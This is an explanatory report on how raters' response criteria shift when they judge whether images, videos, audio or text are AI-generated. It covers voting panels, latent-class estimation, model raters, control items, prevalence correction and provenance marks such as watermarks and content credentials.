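*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Das) reports a comparison of image generators by the research group Epoch AI. American adults were right about 71% of the time on pictures from the first versions of Midjourney, and 54% of the time on pictures from generators released in 2025 or later. Whether a criterion shift could have produced this drop depends on which judgements the percentages include.

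If the figures are hit rates on AI images alone, the fooling rate rose from 29% to 46%. A cut-off 0.45 units higher for the newer images could produce that rise even if the generators had not improved. The cut-off could shift in this way if different people judged the old and new images, or if the two sets were judged at different times. If the same people saw them in mixed order, it could not shift unless they recognised the older style and applied a different standard to it.

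Growing suspicion would instead hide some of the improvement. If the people who judged the newer images had a cut-off 0.3 units lower than the old one, they would have recognised only 42% of those images at the old cut-off, and the real drop would be from 71% to 42%.

Calling 54% "close to chance" makes more sense if the percentages measure accuracy on equal numbers of real and AI images, or in choices between paired images. For hit rates, chance is the share of real images that people call "AI", which need not be 50%. If that share were 25%, a hit rate of 54% would mean a d′ of about 0.8.

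A criterion shift is an implausible explanation for a drop in accuracy from 71% to 54% on a balanced set. A neutral rater who gets 71% right has a d′ of 1.11. For that rater to fall to 54% with the same d′, c would have to reach about +1.9 or −1.9, several times the largest shift in the experiments with warnings and rare deepfakes. If raters judged items in pairs, the criterion would hardly matter, and the drop would correspond to a fall in d′ from about 0.8 to 0.1.

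The choice of images is a more serious rival explanation. Pavão also found 54% accuracy, but with Midjourney images selected to be difficult. Strictly selected images from an old model could look as convincing as a random sample from a new one, so a comparison between generators needs the same subjects and selection method for each.

The Microsoft quiz also suggests that newer generators are not necessarily more convincing. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports that players failed to recognise GAN images 55% of the time, the highest rate for any type of generator, although GANs are the older technology that HYPE tested. All the types appeared in the same game, so a general lean towards "real" or "AI" is unlikely to explain the difference. Roca and colleagues warn against attributing the result to the architecture, because the look of an image comes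 from the training pictures.

### Quality and trust ratings

Suspicion that an item is AI-generated can affect how people rate its quality or trustworthiness, even when nobody asks them whether AI made it. Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that studies how people use websites, tested this in August 2026. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by AI, the researcher Rachel Banawa gave 77 American adults ten seconds with each of six homepages for an invented consulting firm. Only the main photograph differed. Three came from ChatGPT Images 2.0 and three from stock libraries, and nobody told participants which were which.

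Ratings of trust and professionalism did not differ reliably between real and AI-generated photographs. But participants who thought a photograph was AI-generated rated the site lower, whether or not they were right. One of them dismissed a photograph of real people as looking fake.

This is weak evidence that suspicion lowers trust. Pipeline Mag notes that the study reports neither how many participants suspected AI nor a significance test for the difference. Low trust could also cause suspicion, since someone who dislikes a page may look for a reason and settle on AI. Or a glossy, over-lit photograph might make people both suspicious and distrustful. To separate these explanations, researchers could warn a random half of the participants about AI images before they rate the pages, then compare the two groups' ratings of the same pages.

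If suspicion lowers ratings, a criterion shift changes a generator's score even when raters never label an item as AI. Suppose an item loses one point whenever a rater suspects it. The cautious rater's suspicion then lowers AI items by 0.6 points on average and real items by 0.2, while the suspicious rater's lowers them by 0.8 and 0.4. The generator's rating is 0.2 points lower with the suspicious rater, but the gap between AI and real items is 0.4 points with both. Developers who compare ratings from different years should therefore include real items each time and report the difference between the real and AI ratings.

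The effect on averages may be small when nobody has mentioned AI. In the homepage study, the vast majority of participants did not treat the question of whether AI was involved as a priority. If 5% of viewings aroused suspicion and each suspicion lowered the rating by one point, the average would fall by 0.05 points, far too little to detect with 77 participants.

Labelling experiments can show what happens when people believe AI made something, though a label also removes the doubt that a suspicious viewer has. The results are mixed. Pipeline Mag describes a study in which Yang, Liu, He and Chu showed 276 people a product page with an "AI-generated" watermark, a "human-generated" one or none. The AI watermark lowered the perceived authenticity of a power bank's page by about half a point (p = 0.049), but the fall across both products was not statistically significant. The watermark also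 had a separate positive effect on people's intention to buy.

Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* likewise found no consistent reaction across the research it reviewed. In one experiment, readers rated a text's quality lower when told that AI had generated it. In another, strangers played a trust game for real money, and labeling a message as written with AI help reduced neither the amount they sent nor their trust in the message's sender. Developers therefore probably can't correct for suspicion of AI by adjusting every rating by a fixed amount.

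Trust can also vary for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the experiment with undisclosed teammates, people rated their trust in AI teammates at 5.22 out of 7 and in human teammates at 5.47, although they could not reliably tell them apart. The AI's manner made a larger difference. Supportive AI teammates averaged 5.57, slightly above the humans, and those set up to disagree averaged 4.87.

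## Whether more raters, or model raters, remove the shift

Teams that don't trust a single rater usually take the majority verdict of several people or have an AI model judge instead. Majority voting removes much of the random error but keeps any bias the raters share. Following the news can make human raters more suspicious, which doesn't happen to a model, but models have biases of their own, and some are much more biased than people.

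### A majority of nine

Suppose nine raters judge every item independently, and an item gets the label "AI" if at least five of them say so. If each rater says "AI" with probability q, the chance of that label is

Σ C(9, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(9 − k), summed from k = 5 to k = 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of nine. Using H for q gives the panel's hit rate, and using F gives its false-alarm rate. In the table, c is positive for the cautious raters and negative for the suspicious ones.

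| Raters | Cautious raters: H and F | Suspicious raters: H and F | d′ | Size of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% and 20% | 80% and 40% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 65% and 10% | 90% and 35% | 1.64 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 73% and 2% | 98% and 27% | 2.69 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 85% and 0.04% | 99.96% and 15% | 4.39 | 1.18 |

A vote among nine raters discriminates far better than one rater does, but its criterion shift, c, is also larger. Voting cancels part of the random variation in people's impressions, which narrows both bell curves while the cut-off stays where it was. The cut-off is then more standard deviations from the midpoint. The ratio of c to d′ hardly changes, but the shift still causes extra errors. The nine suspicious raters call 27% of real items "AI", while a neutral panel with a d′ of 2.69 would do so for 9%.

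On the invented platform, where 10% of items are AI-generated, a single cautious rater would label 24% of items "AI" and a single suspicious rater 44%. Pooling nine raters of each kind lowers these figures to 9% and 34%, but increases the false rise between January and June from 20 percentage points to 25.

Voting reduces false alarms only while F is below one half. If a warning lowered the suspicious raters' criterion by another 0.4, about as much as some warnings did in experiments, each of them would call 56% of real items "AI". A majority vote among nine of them would mislabel 64% of real items, and a larger panel would mislabel even more.

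A stricter voting rule can offset a lean toward "AI". If the label "AI" required six votes out of nine, the suspicious panel would have an H of 91% and an F of 10%, which is almost neutral. But the same rule would make the cautious panel miss more than half of the AI items, so a team has to know which way its raters lean before it chooses a rule.

Pooling ratings cancels out response biases that differ from person to person. For example, a panel of four cautious raters, four suspicious ones and one neutral one has a c of exactly 0. Pooling works well for the large individual differences that experiments have found, but poorly for anything that shifts all the raters in the same direction, such as a year of news about fakes.

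### Items that fool nearly everyone

The figures above assume that raters make their mistakes on different items. Suppose instead that 15% of real items look AI-made to 90% of raters, and the other 85% look AI-made to only about 8% of raters. A single cautious rater still has an F of 20%. But a majority of nine calls 15% of real items "AI" instead of 2%, and a majority of 900 would do no better. The photograph of American troops in the Microsoft quiz is an item of this kind. A majority of nine players picked at random would call it "AI" more than 99% of the time.

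*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much such items matter. Website visitors and people recruited for the study judged 50 short videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes, on a slider from certainly real to certainly fake. The recruited participants were right 66% of the time, and the average of their answers was right for 76% of the videos. Each video received about 85 judgements. If raters with the same hit and false-alarm rates had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 95% of the videos, so many of the errors must have fallen on the same videos.

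The averages for the website's visitors were better, at 80%, or 86% for those who had seen at least ten videos. Even so, each crowd got between 5 and 12 videos wrong that a leading detection model got right. The crowds and the model both got two deepfakes wrong. One was extremely blurry, and the other showed an actress from a low angle with glare on her glasses.

The recruited crowd also shows that a lean can remain after averaging. Its members recognised 57% of deepfakes and called roughly 19% of real videos fake, much like the invented cautious rater. The area under the crowd's ROC curve was 0.936. If the bell-curve model holds, a neutral cut-off would have classified about 43 of the 50 videos correctly, whereas the crowd got 38 right. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected from a shared lean towards "real".

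That lean changed during the session. With each further video, the recruited participants became 0.9% more likely to call any video a deepfake, while their overall accuracy did not change. By the last of 20 videos, their accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher on deepfakes and 18 points lower on real videos. If those changes centred on the average rates, c fell by about 0.6 within one session, as much as the gap between the cautious and the suspicious rater. Participants saw the detection model's verdict after each answer. The verdict favoured "deepfake" nearly as often as "real", and participants may have learned from this that they had been too trusting. Averaging over raters cannot remove such drift if they all judge the same items at the end of a session.

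Josephs and colleagues calculated majority verdicts in an exploratory analysis of their deepfake experiments. When half the clips were deepfakes, the majority was right on 84% of clips and individuals on 73%. When a fifth were deepfakes, the majority was right on 82%. It was also right on 82% of two-second clips and on 80% when people had to count digits while watching, but on only 72% of blurred clips. The researchers conclude that changes in viewing conditions affect group verdicts less than individual ones.

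That conclusion is doubtful when deepfakes are rare. If the 82% is accuracy on the mix of clips that people saw, a panel that called every clip real would have scored 80%. The analysis doesn't report the majority's hit or false-alarm rates, so we can't tell whether pooling removed the individuals' strong lean towards "real". When half the clips were fake, a majority vote of nine independent raters with the individuals' rates would have been 93% accurate, which again points to shared errors.

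Not every study finds so much overlap. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 200 people judged two sets of 1,000 videos, with about six people per video. Individuals were right 74.3% of the time on one set and 78.4% on the other, while their pooled answers were right 89.0% and 92.8% of the time. The pooled accuracy is almost exactly what a simple majority of six independent raters would achieve. This doesn't prove that the errors were independent, because the pooling also used people's confidence, which carries extra information. It also gave more weight to people who had been accurate on other videos, which requires knowing the right answers.

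Most of the confident errors in people's pooled verdicts were deepfakes judged real: 14 of 19 in the first set of videos and all 8 in the second. Pooled AI detectors made eight confident errors, all on real videos that they called fake. No video caused a confident error in both groups, and averaging people's verdicts with the detectors' eliminated such errors. Averaging also raised overall accuracy to 94.1% on the first set, but did not improve it on the second, where the detectors were poor. The errors cancelled because the two groups happened to lean in opposite directions. Averaging the same detectors with people who tend to call videos fake would not have this benefit.

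Pooling listeners' answers also greatly improves discrimination between genuine and synthetic speech. In Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), *Warning*, individual listeners caught 73% of synthetic clips and called 32% of genuine ones fake. The area under the ROC curve was about 74% to 76% for individuals and 94% to 96% for averaged answers. This improvement doesn't show whether pooling removes a shift toward answering "fake" or "genuine", since nine cautious raters would get the same area as nine suspicious ones. Hearing five synthetic examples beforehand helped individuals slightly, but the benefit vanished once the researchers averaged the answers.

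### Estimating error rates from disagreement

A more ambitious way to use several raters is to estimate each rater's H and F from the pattern of their answers, without knowing which items are AI-generated. Statisticians call this latent-class analysis, because an item's true class is latent, or hidden. The best-known version for human labels dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. If three raters' errors are independent given the truth, the share of items that all three call "AI" is

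p · H₁ · H₂ · H₃ + (1 − p) · F₁ · F₂ · F₃

where p is the true share of AI items. Every other combination of answers has a similar formula, with 1 − H or 1 − F for each rater who said "real". Three raters can produce eight combinations, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: p, three hit rates and three false-alarm rates.

One rater's labels are not enough to separate the rater's criterion from the share of items that are AI. A rater who labels 44% of items "AI" could be the suspicious rater on a platform where 10% of items are AI, or the cautious rater on one where 60% are. Three suspicious raters on the first platform would agree with each other to a different extent than three cautious raters on the second. The table gives the expected numbers for 1,000 items.

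| Raters who say "AI" | Suspicious raters, 10% of items AI | Cautious raters, 60% of items AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 109 | 133 |
| Two | 298 | 298 |
| One | 398 | 326 |
| None | 195 | 243 |

Cautious raters on the second platform agree more often because AI and real items are more evenly mixed there, so more of the variation in their answers comes from the items. A sample of 1,000 items would normally be enough to distinguish the two situations.

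*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how a program finds the values by alternating between two steps. Starting from rough guesses, it uses the raters' answers and the current error rates to calculate the probability that each item is AI-generated. It then uses these probabilities to recalculate the base rate and each rater's error rates, and repeats both steps until the values settle. The estimates would fit the answers equally well with the names of the two classes swapped, so the analyst also has to assume that at least one rater answers "AI" more often for AI-generated items than for real ones.

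Dawid–Skene can handle a rater's lean toward one label because it estimates separate error rates for the two classes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three annotators per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. Some of that advantage arose because two of the twelve simulated annotators were deliberately adversarial. The simulation also made errors independent, as Dawid–Skene requires. A related method called GLAD adds a difficulty parameter for each item, but in its usual form it gives a rater the same chance of being right on an AI item as on a real item of equal difficulty, so it cannot represent a rater's criterion.

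*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) describes a method that needs only two raters. The analyst splits the items into two groups with different shares of AI-generated items and assumes that each rater has the same error rates in both. That assumption is risky for AI-generated media. Raters who notice that some images come from an AI-art forum and others from a news agency will probably expect more fakes among the forum images and apply a different criterion to each group.

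Shared illusions distort the estimates more. Suppose again that 15% of the real items look AI-made to nine raters in ten, and that three raters, each with the cautious rater's true rates, judge items from a platform where 10% are AI-made. The best fit to their answers has 21% AI items, an H of 83% and an F of 8%.

| | True value | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI items | 10% | 21% |
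| H | 60% | 83% |
| F | 20% | 8% |

The method groups items by how people answer, so real items that nearly everyone mistakes for AI end up in the class called "AI", and the raters appear to have judged them correctly. With three raters, these wrong estimates exactly reproduce how often each combination of answers occurs, so the problem can't be detected from the data. In the extreme case, three suspicious raters who form the same impression of every item always agree, and the method would estimate that they never make a mistake and that 44% of the platform is AI-generated.

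Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares tests for a gene variant, notes that when tests' errors are positively correlated, the tests look more accurate than they are on both positive and negative cases. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the estimated share of patients with the condition can also be wrong.

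Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain that another parasite in a patient's blood may trigger false positives on several tests. Similarly, studio lighting may make a real portrait look artificial to several raters. Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for shared errors even when researchers are unsure that any exist, because the extra flexibility reduces precision only slightly.

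With more than three raters, analysts can check whether a model that allows for correlated errors fits better. But Keddie and colleagues' simulations included one test that worked differently from the other four and did not share their errors. A panel of people who all judge by appearance has no equivalent of that test. Their votes can show that some items form a group that looks AI-made, but only outside evidence, such as control items, can show how many of those items are real.

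### Models that judge images

A model could rate each item with no memory of the previous one, no fatigue and no influence from the day's news. Kim and colleagues sent each portrait to the models in a separate request, so a model had no record of how often it had already answered "AI". This rules out the effects of rare targets and of carry-over between batches. Separate requests do not make a model neutral, however, as a selection of their results shows. The last column gives the share of items that each rater would call "AI" on the invented platform.

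| Rater | H | F | d′ | c | Items called "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 30% |
| 1,667 adults | 85% | 14% | About 2.1 | About 0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 | 3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick told AI portraits from real ones about equally well, and about as well as the two invented raters. Yet one model would report that 71% of the platform was AI-generated, and the other 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol gets the true share right only because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel at that base rate.

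A model's maker and price don't reliably predict its lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company as Opus 4.8, was nearly balanced. If a team switched from one to the other halfway through a project, its labels would shift far more than any warning has shifted human raters' labels.

The models' verdicts also depended on the four labelled pictures that Kim and colleagues showed them first. Over six runs with different example pictures, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once, though only 11% did for Claude Fable 5, the most stable model. Some of this was ordinary noise, since answers also changed when the researchers repeated an identical prompt 15 days later. GPT-5.4 changed 11.6% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 1.5%. With a model as stable as Sonnet 4.6, voting over repeated runs of the same prompt would achieve little, because the runs would nearly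 always agree.

Asking a model to explain its answers would not reveal a lean either. Models that mentioned over-smooth skin were 24 percentage points more accurate than average on AI images and 78 points less accurate than average on real photographs. They mostly mentioned it when they answered "AI", whether or not that answer was correct. Telling four models to answer like a person in their twenties or sixties changed the share of "AI" answers by at most 3.3 points, but that small trial did not include Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

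Panels of different models, like panels of people, tend to make errors on the same pictures. Fifteen of the 19 models were worse at spotting portraits from ChatGPT-4o than those from Imagen 3, as people were. Tan and colleagues compared photographs used as evidence and found even closer agreement among models about which items were hard. Combining models might cancel opposite biases toward answering "real" or "AI-generated", but the shared errors would remain.

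### Models that judge text

The study of German texts, *Represented but misread*, tested directly whether the prompt sets the criterion. It had six small open-weight models label chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries as "human" or "AI", and tested each model before and after it was trained as an assistant.

Changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever share the prompt stated, so c could not change. Across all 72, c changed by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14. Reversing the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78 on average. One model called 89% of the chat messages "AI" with one order and none with the other. Merely including a sentence about the share of AI texts moved c by 0.42.

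People usually shift their criterion less in response to a stated base rate than the formula for the best criterion implies, and so did the models before further training. Afterward, five of the six shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the formula implies. For Gemma 3 4B, stating the share of human texts first, instead of the share of AI texts, cut the shift almost by half. A prompt that mentions how common fakes have become could therefore shift a model's criterion more than alarming news may shift people's.

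These were small models that often discriminated no better than chance, so the exact numbers may not apply to the strongest ones. But a pilot with commercial models also found a marked lean. Four models judged AI-written chat messages using five versions of a prompt, and none called more than 16% of the messages "AI" with any version, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages themselves. Opus 4.6 had a very high cut-off for answering "AI", since its confidence ratings still separated AI from human messages fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt.

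A model rater's criterion therefore depends on the model and the prompt, whereas a human rater's may drift with the news. Switching to a model rater is worthwhile for comparisons over time, provided that nothing about the rater changes. A company can update or withdraw a hosted model, but a team that keeps a copy of an open-weight model and its exact prompt can judge June's items with January's criterion, which is not assured with human raters. The estimated share of AI items may still be badly wrong in both months.

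## How to measure, correct and avoid the shift

A labelling team can detect a criterion shift by mixing control items, whose provenance it knows, into every batch without telling the raters which they are. The team can then calculate H, F and c from the answers to these items and compare them across batches by date. It needs both AI-generated and real control items, because a rise in H alone could mean either that raters have become more suspicious or that they have become better at telling the two apart.

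### How many control items

The number depends on how small a shift the team wants to notice. With n AI and n real control items, the sampling variance of c is about

[H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))² + F(1 − F)/φ(z(F))²] / 4n

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For either of the invented raters this comes to 0.91/n, and comparing two batches doubles it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, each batch needs

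n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 1.82 / δ² ≈ 14.3 / δ²

| Change in c | Control items of each class, per batch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,430 |
| 0.2 | 360 |
| 0.4 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 40 |

Relatively few control items are needed to detect a change from the cautious to the suspicious rater, or a shift of 0.4, which is about the size that some warnings produced. Detecting a shift of 0.2 takes 720 control items in every batch, which adds 7% to the work on a batch of 10,000 items and 72% on a batch of 1,000. Tracking individual raters this precisely would take 720 judgements from each one, so most teams could detect only large shifts in individual raters.

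The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If nine raters judge the same 40 AI items, their 360 answers contain less information than answers about 360 different items, because raters tend to be fooled by the same items. Using the same 40 items in both batches prevents chance differences between items from affecting the comparison, as long as the raters don't remember them.

### Which control items

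Obvious fakes make poor control items. If the AI control items looked 3 units more artificial than the real ones, the cautious rater would catch 98.5% of them and the suspicious rater 99.7%, a difference that only a very large sample could reveal. The control items should be about as hard to judge as the unknown ones.

Control items can look different from the rest because their provenance is known. A photograph with a documented history is often a clean camera original, whereas items of unknown origin may have lost detail through years of reposting. Raters could learn to recognise the clean ones. To prevent this, the team can compress, crop and resize its control items to match the rest.

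Control items also become outdated as generators improve, because January's fakes will stop resembling the unknown items. But if the team switches to newer, better fakes, c will rise even though no rater has moved their cut-off. A careful team would keep one fixed set to track the criterion and a fresh one to estimate current error rates, which would roughly double the cost.

Adding control items may also shift the criterion they are meant to measure. In a batch of 1,000 items, 100 of them AI, adding 360 AI and 360 real control items raises the share of AI items from 10% to 27%. Keeping the share at 10% would take 3,240 real control items alongside the 360 AI ones. In a batch of 10,000 that is also 10% AI, the same 720 control items would raise the share only to about 13%. The problem may be small, since the mix had no reliable effect on people who judged skin lesions without feedback. Keeping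 the number and mix of control items constant at least prevents them from creating a false trend.

The order of control items also matters. In *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, people's criterion shifted in favour of the answer they had just given, with no change in d′. Simulations by Vloeberghs and colleagues showed that slow drift in the criterion can produce a similar pattern. In either case, control items scattered at random through a batch give a better average of the criterion than a single block at the start.

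### Correcting a total

Once a team knows H and F, it can correct its estimate of how many items are AI-generated. If p is the true share of AI items, the share labelled "AI", q, combines the hits and the false alarms:

q = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests. In the earlier test set with 20% AI items, the suspicious rater labelled 48% "AI", and (0.48 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) gives the true proportion, 0.20. The cautious rater labelled 28% "AI", and (0.28 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20) also gives 0.20.

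The correction fixes the totals but not the individual labels. In that set, two thirds of the items the suspicious rater labels "AI" are real, and the formula can't be used to tell which ones.

Some detector scores are also totals, so the formula can correct them. The suspicious rater labelled about 73% of the better detector's flagged items "AI". Using this figure as q gives about 82%, the detector's true precision. But this works only if the rater makes mistakes as often on flagged items as on other items of the same class. The detector that reproduced the suspicious rater's labels had a measured precision of 100%, which the formula turns into 150%. This impossible result shows that the detector and the rater share errors, but a detector that only partly reproduced the rater's labels could give a wrong result that looks plausible.

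Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that estimates below 0 or above 1 arise when the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Out-of-date rates can cause this. If a team applied the suspicious rater's rates to the cautious rater's labels, it would get −30%, which is clearly impossible. The opposite mistake gives 70%, which is plausible enough that the team might report it. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of disease surveillance, notes that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if the test's characteristics stay constant. A rater's H and F may change, so the team should measure them in the same period as the labels being corrected.

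The rates must also fit the material being rated. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* calls for unbiased estimates of accuracy for the given application. Suppose the suspicious rater calls 40% of the real, polished photographs in a batch "AI", but only 20% of the plain snapshots the team used as real controls. The formula would then estimate the batch's AI share at 47% when the true share is 20%.

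Even with suitable control items, the estimate is imprecise. Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula that allows for uncertainty in H and F. For 1,000 items labelled by the suspicious rater, the 95% margin around the estimate of 20% is about 21 percentage points with 100 control items of each class, and 13 points with 360 of each. Most of this uncertainty comes from F because most of the items are real, so adding real control items helps more than adding AI ones.

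Edwards and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

The formula becomes unstable as H approaches F. An error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate by 2.5 points for the invented raters, and would move it by about 7 points for the viewers in Runway's test, whose H and F were much closer together. If H equals F, q is the same whatever the true share is. The correction will therefore work least well on the most convincing fakes. Latent-class methods need no control items, but they count a real item as AI if nearly every rater mistakes it for AI.

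### Steadying the rater

A team can try to keep the criterion from shifting instead of correcting labels afterwards. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with a total of 518 adults, about half of whom were told after every trial whether they had been right. Feedback reduced their response bias and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but they became no better at telling the stimuli apart, even after seven days of training. The researchers conclude that feedback lets people adjust their strategy but does not directly improve perception.

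Other tasks have given better results. In *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, people became better at deciding whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person. The gain carried over to new faces shown without feedback, specifically among people who had done poorly on a screening test. A labelling team might therefore see some improvement in d′, but a steadier criterion is the more dependable benefit.

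Feedback can do harm if its "correct" answers are wrong. *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* found that biased feedback impaired people's judgements, which recovered after the feedback stopped. A team that used a previous rater's labels as the answers would teach new raters that person's bias. Feedback on a set with few fakes also leads people to adopt a stricter criterion, which can carry over into later batches, so a balanced training set is safer. The team also needs separate items for training and measurement, because raters may remember the class of an item they trained on.

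Telling raters what share of AI items to expect is easy. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, the criterion c was +0.69 after a cue that a target was unlikely and −0.02 after a cue that it was likely, with no reliable change in sensitivity (d′). After a neutral cue, c was +0.42, so raters can still be biased after a neutral statement. Köbis and colleagues' participants were also biased, although they knew the odds were even.

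The team usually doesn't know the true share of AI-generated items, and giving raters a wrong figure could bias every label. But a constant wrong figure distorts comparisons over time less than a belief that changes with the news. Telling raters how serious each kind of error is, or paying equally for both kinds of correct answer as *HYPE* did, may also help keep their standards constant. But people rarely shift their criterion as far as the formula for the best criterion implies, so a team can't set c to a chosen value by telling raters how serious the errors are.

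### Changing the question

A confidence scale lets the team choose the cut-off after the raters have finished. Suppose raters use six grades, and in January they put 20% of the real control items in the three most AI-like grades. By June they have become more suspicious and put 40% of the real control items in those three grades, including 20% in the two most AI-like grades. If the team counts only those two grades as "AI" in June, its labels will be comparable with January's. In practice, the boundary between two grades will rarely fall exactly where the team needs it.

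The grades can also shift unevenly. The cues about likely and unlikely targets changed how much evidence people wanted before reporting high confidence. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reviews many manipulations that raised confidence but left accuracy the same or lower. The team therefore has to calibrate the grades with control items in every batch.

Asking raters how confident they are may itself shift their criterion. In *Metacognitive Practice Induces Conservative Response Biases*, Vegas, Trowbridge and colleagues had 186 people report whether a target was present, and found that practice at judging their own decisions made them more conservative. Adding a confidence scale halfway through a project could therefore cause the kind of shift the team wants to prevent.

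With an "unsure" option, raters don't have to guess, but they have to set a second cut-off. A rater might say "AI" only where the cautious rater would, "real" only where the suspicious rater would, and "unsure" in between. This rater would be unsure about 20% of the AI items and 20% of the real ones. On a set with 20% AI items, discarding the unsure items would leave labels that are 75% correct, slightly worse than the 76% that the cautious rater achieves on the whole set. The team would do better to keep "unsure" as a separate verdict and try to find out where those items came from.

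Paired choices need no cut-off. If a photograph and an AI-edited copy of it are both circulating, raters can say which looks more artificial.

Most unknown items have no such partner, but a team could show each one beside a randomly chosen photograph known to be real and ask the same question. If the unknown item is also real, raters should pick it half the time, so F is 50% by design. The invented raters score 78% on pairs, so H is 78%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of the share of AI items that doesn't depend on the raters' criterion. The difference between H and F shrinks from 40 to 28 percentage points, so the team would need about twice as many judgements for the same precision. F stays at 50% only if the known photographs look as polished and as compressed as the real ones in the batch.

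### Labels from provenance

A label taken from a record of how the item was made doesn't depend on the raters' criterion. The most reliable records are those the team building the dataset keeps itself. The team can generate the fakes and log the model, prompt and date for each, and it can commission real photographs or recordings and keep the original camera files. DeepSpeak was built in much this way. But items made for a dataset may differ from those that circulate online.

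For items found online, a team can look for content credentials or watermarks. Content credentials, which follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are signed statements about a file's origin and edits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in 2023 Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to add them, but they are optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the image or sound itself. It carries less information than a credential but can survive long enough to link the file to a fuller record, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026).

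Marking became much more common in 2026. By May, Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI announced that it would add SynthID to its images alongside credentials (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It extended the watermark to audio in July, and in October it announced that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the European Union.

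EU law now requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. The deadlines are 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for those already on the market (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code also commit to making the marks as hard to remove as they can and to offering detection tools (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

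### What a missing mark means

A missing mark still doesn't prove that an item is real. OpenAI's help page warns that one of its images may show no signal because someone stripped the metadata, the watermark degraded, the image came from an unsupported source or it predates the marks. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that many other image tools have little incentive to adopt such standards. For text, Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) warns that paraphrasing can be used to attack any watermark and that detection works less well on short passages.

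Treating unmarked items as real would create new label errors. Suppose a dataset maker finds marks on 60% of the AI items on the invented platform and on none of the real ones. Of every 1,000 items, 940 have no mark, and 40 of those are AI. If the maker labelled all 940 "real", a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would appear to have an FPR of 8.6%. The marked fakes would also come mainly from companies that follow the rules, so a test set built from them would be of little use for measuring how detectors handle other generators.

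*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that missing credentials could be a reason for suspicion only if people applied credentials to all content, real and synthetic. That is a long way off. In October 2026, the UK government was still only trialling credentials on its own material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

Platforms' own "AI" labels have the same gap. Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Signals of Provenance* that YouTube and TikTok require creators to disclose realistic AI content, while Meta requires this for video and audio but not for images. The platforms also apply some labels automatically, but AI content that a creator doesn't disclose may still go unlabeled.

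### What a mark can prove

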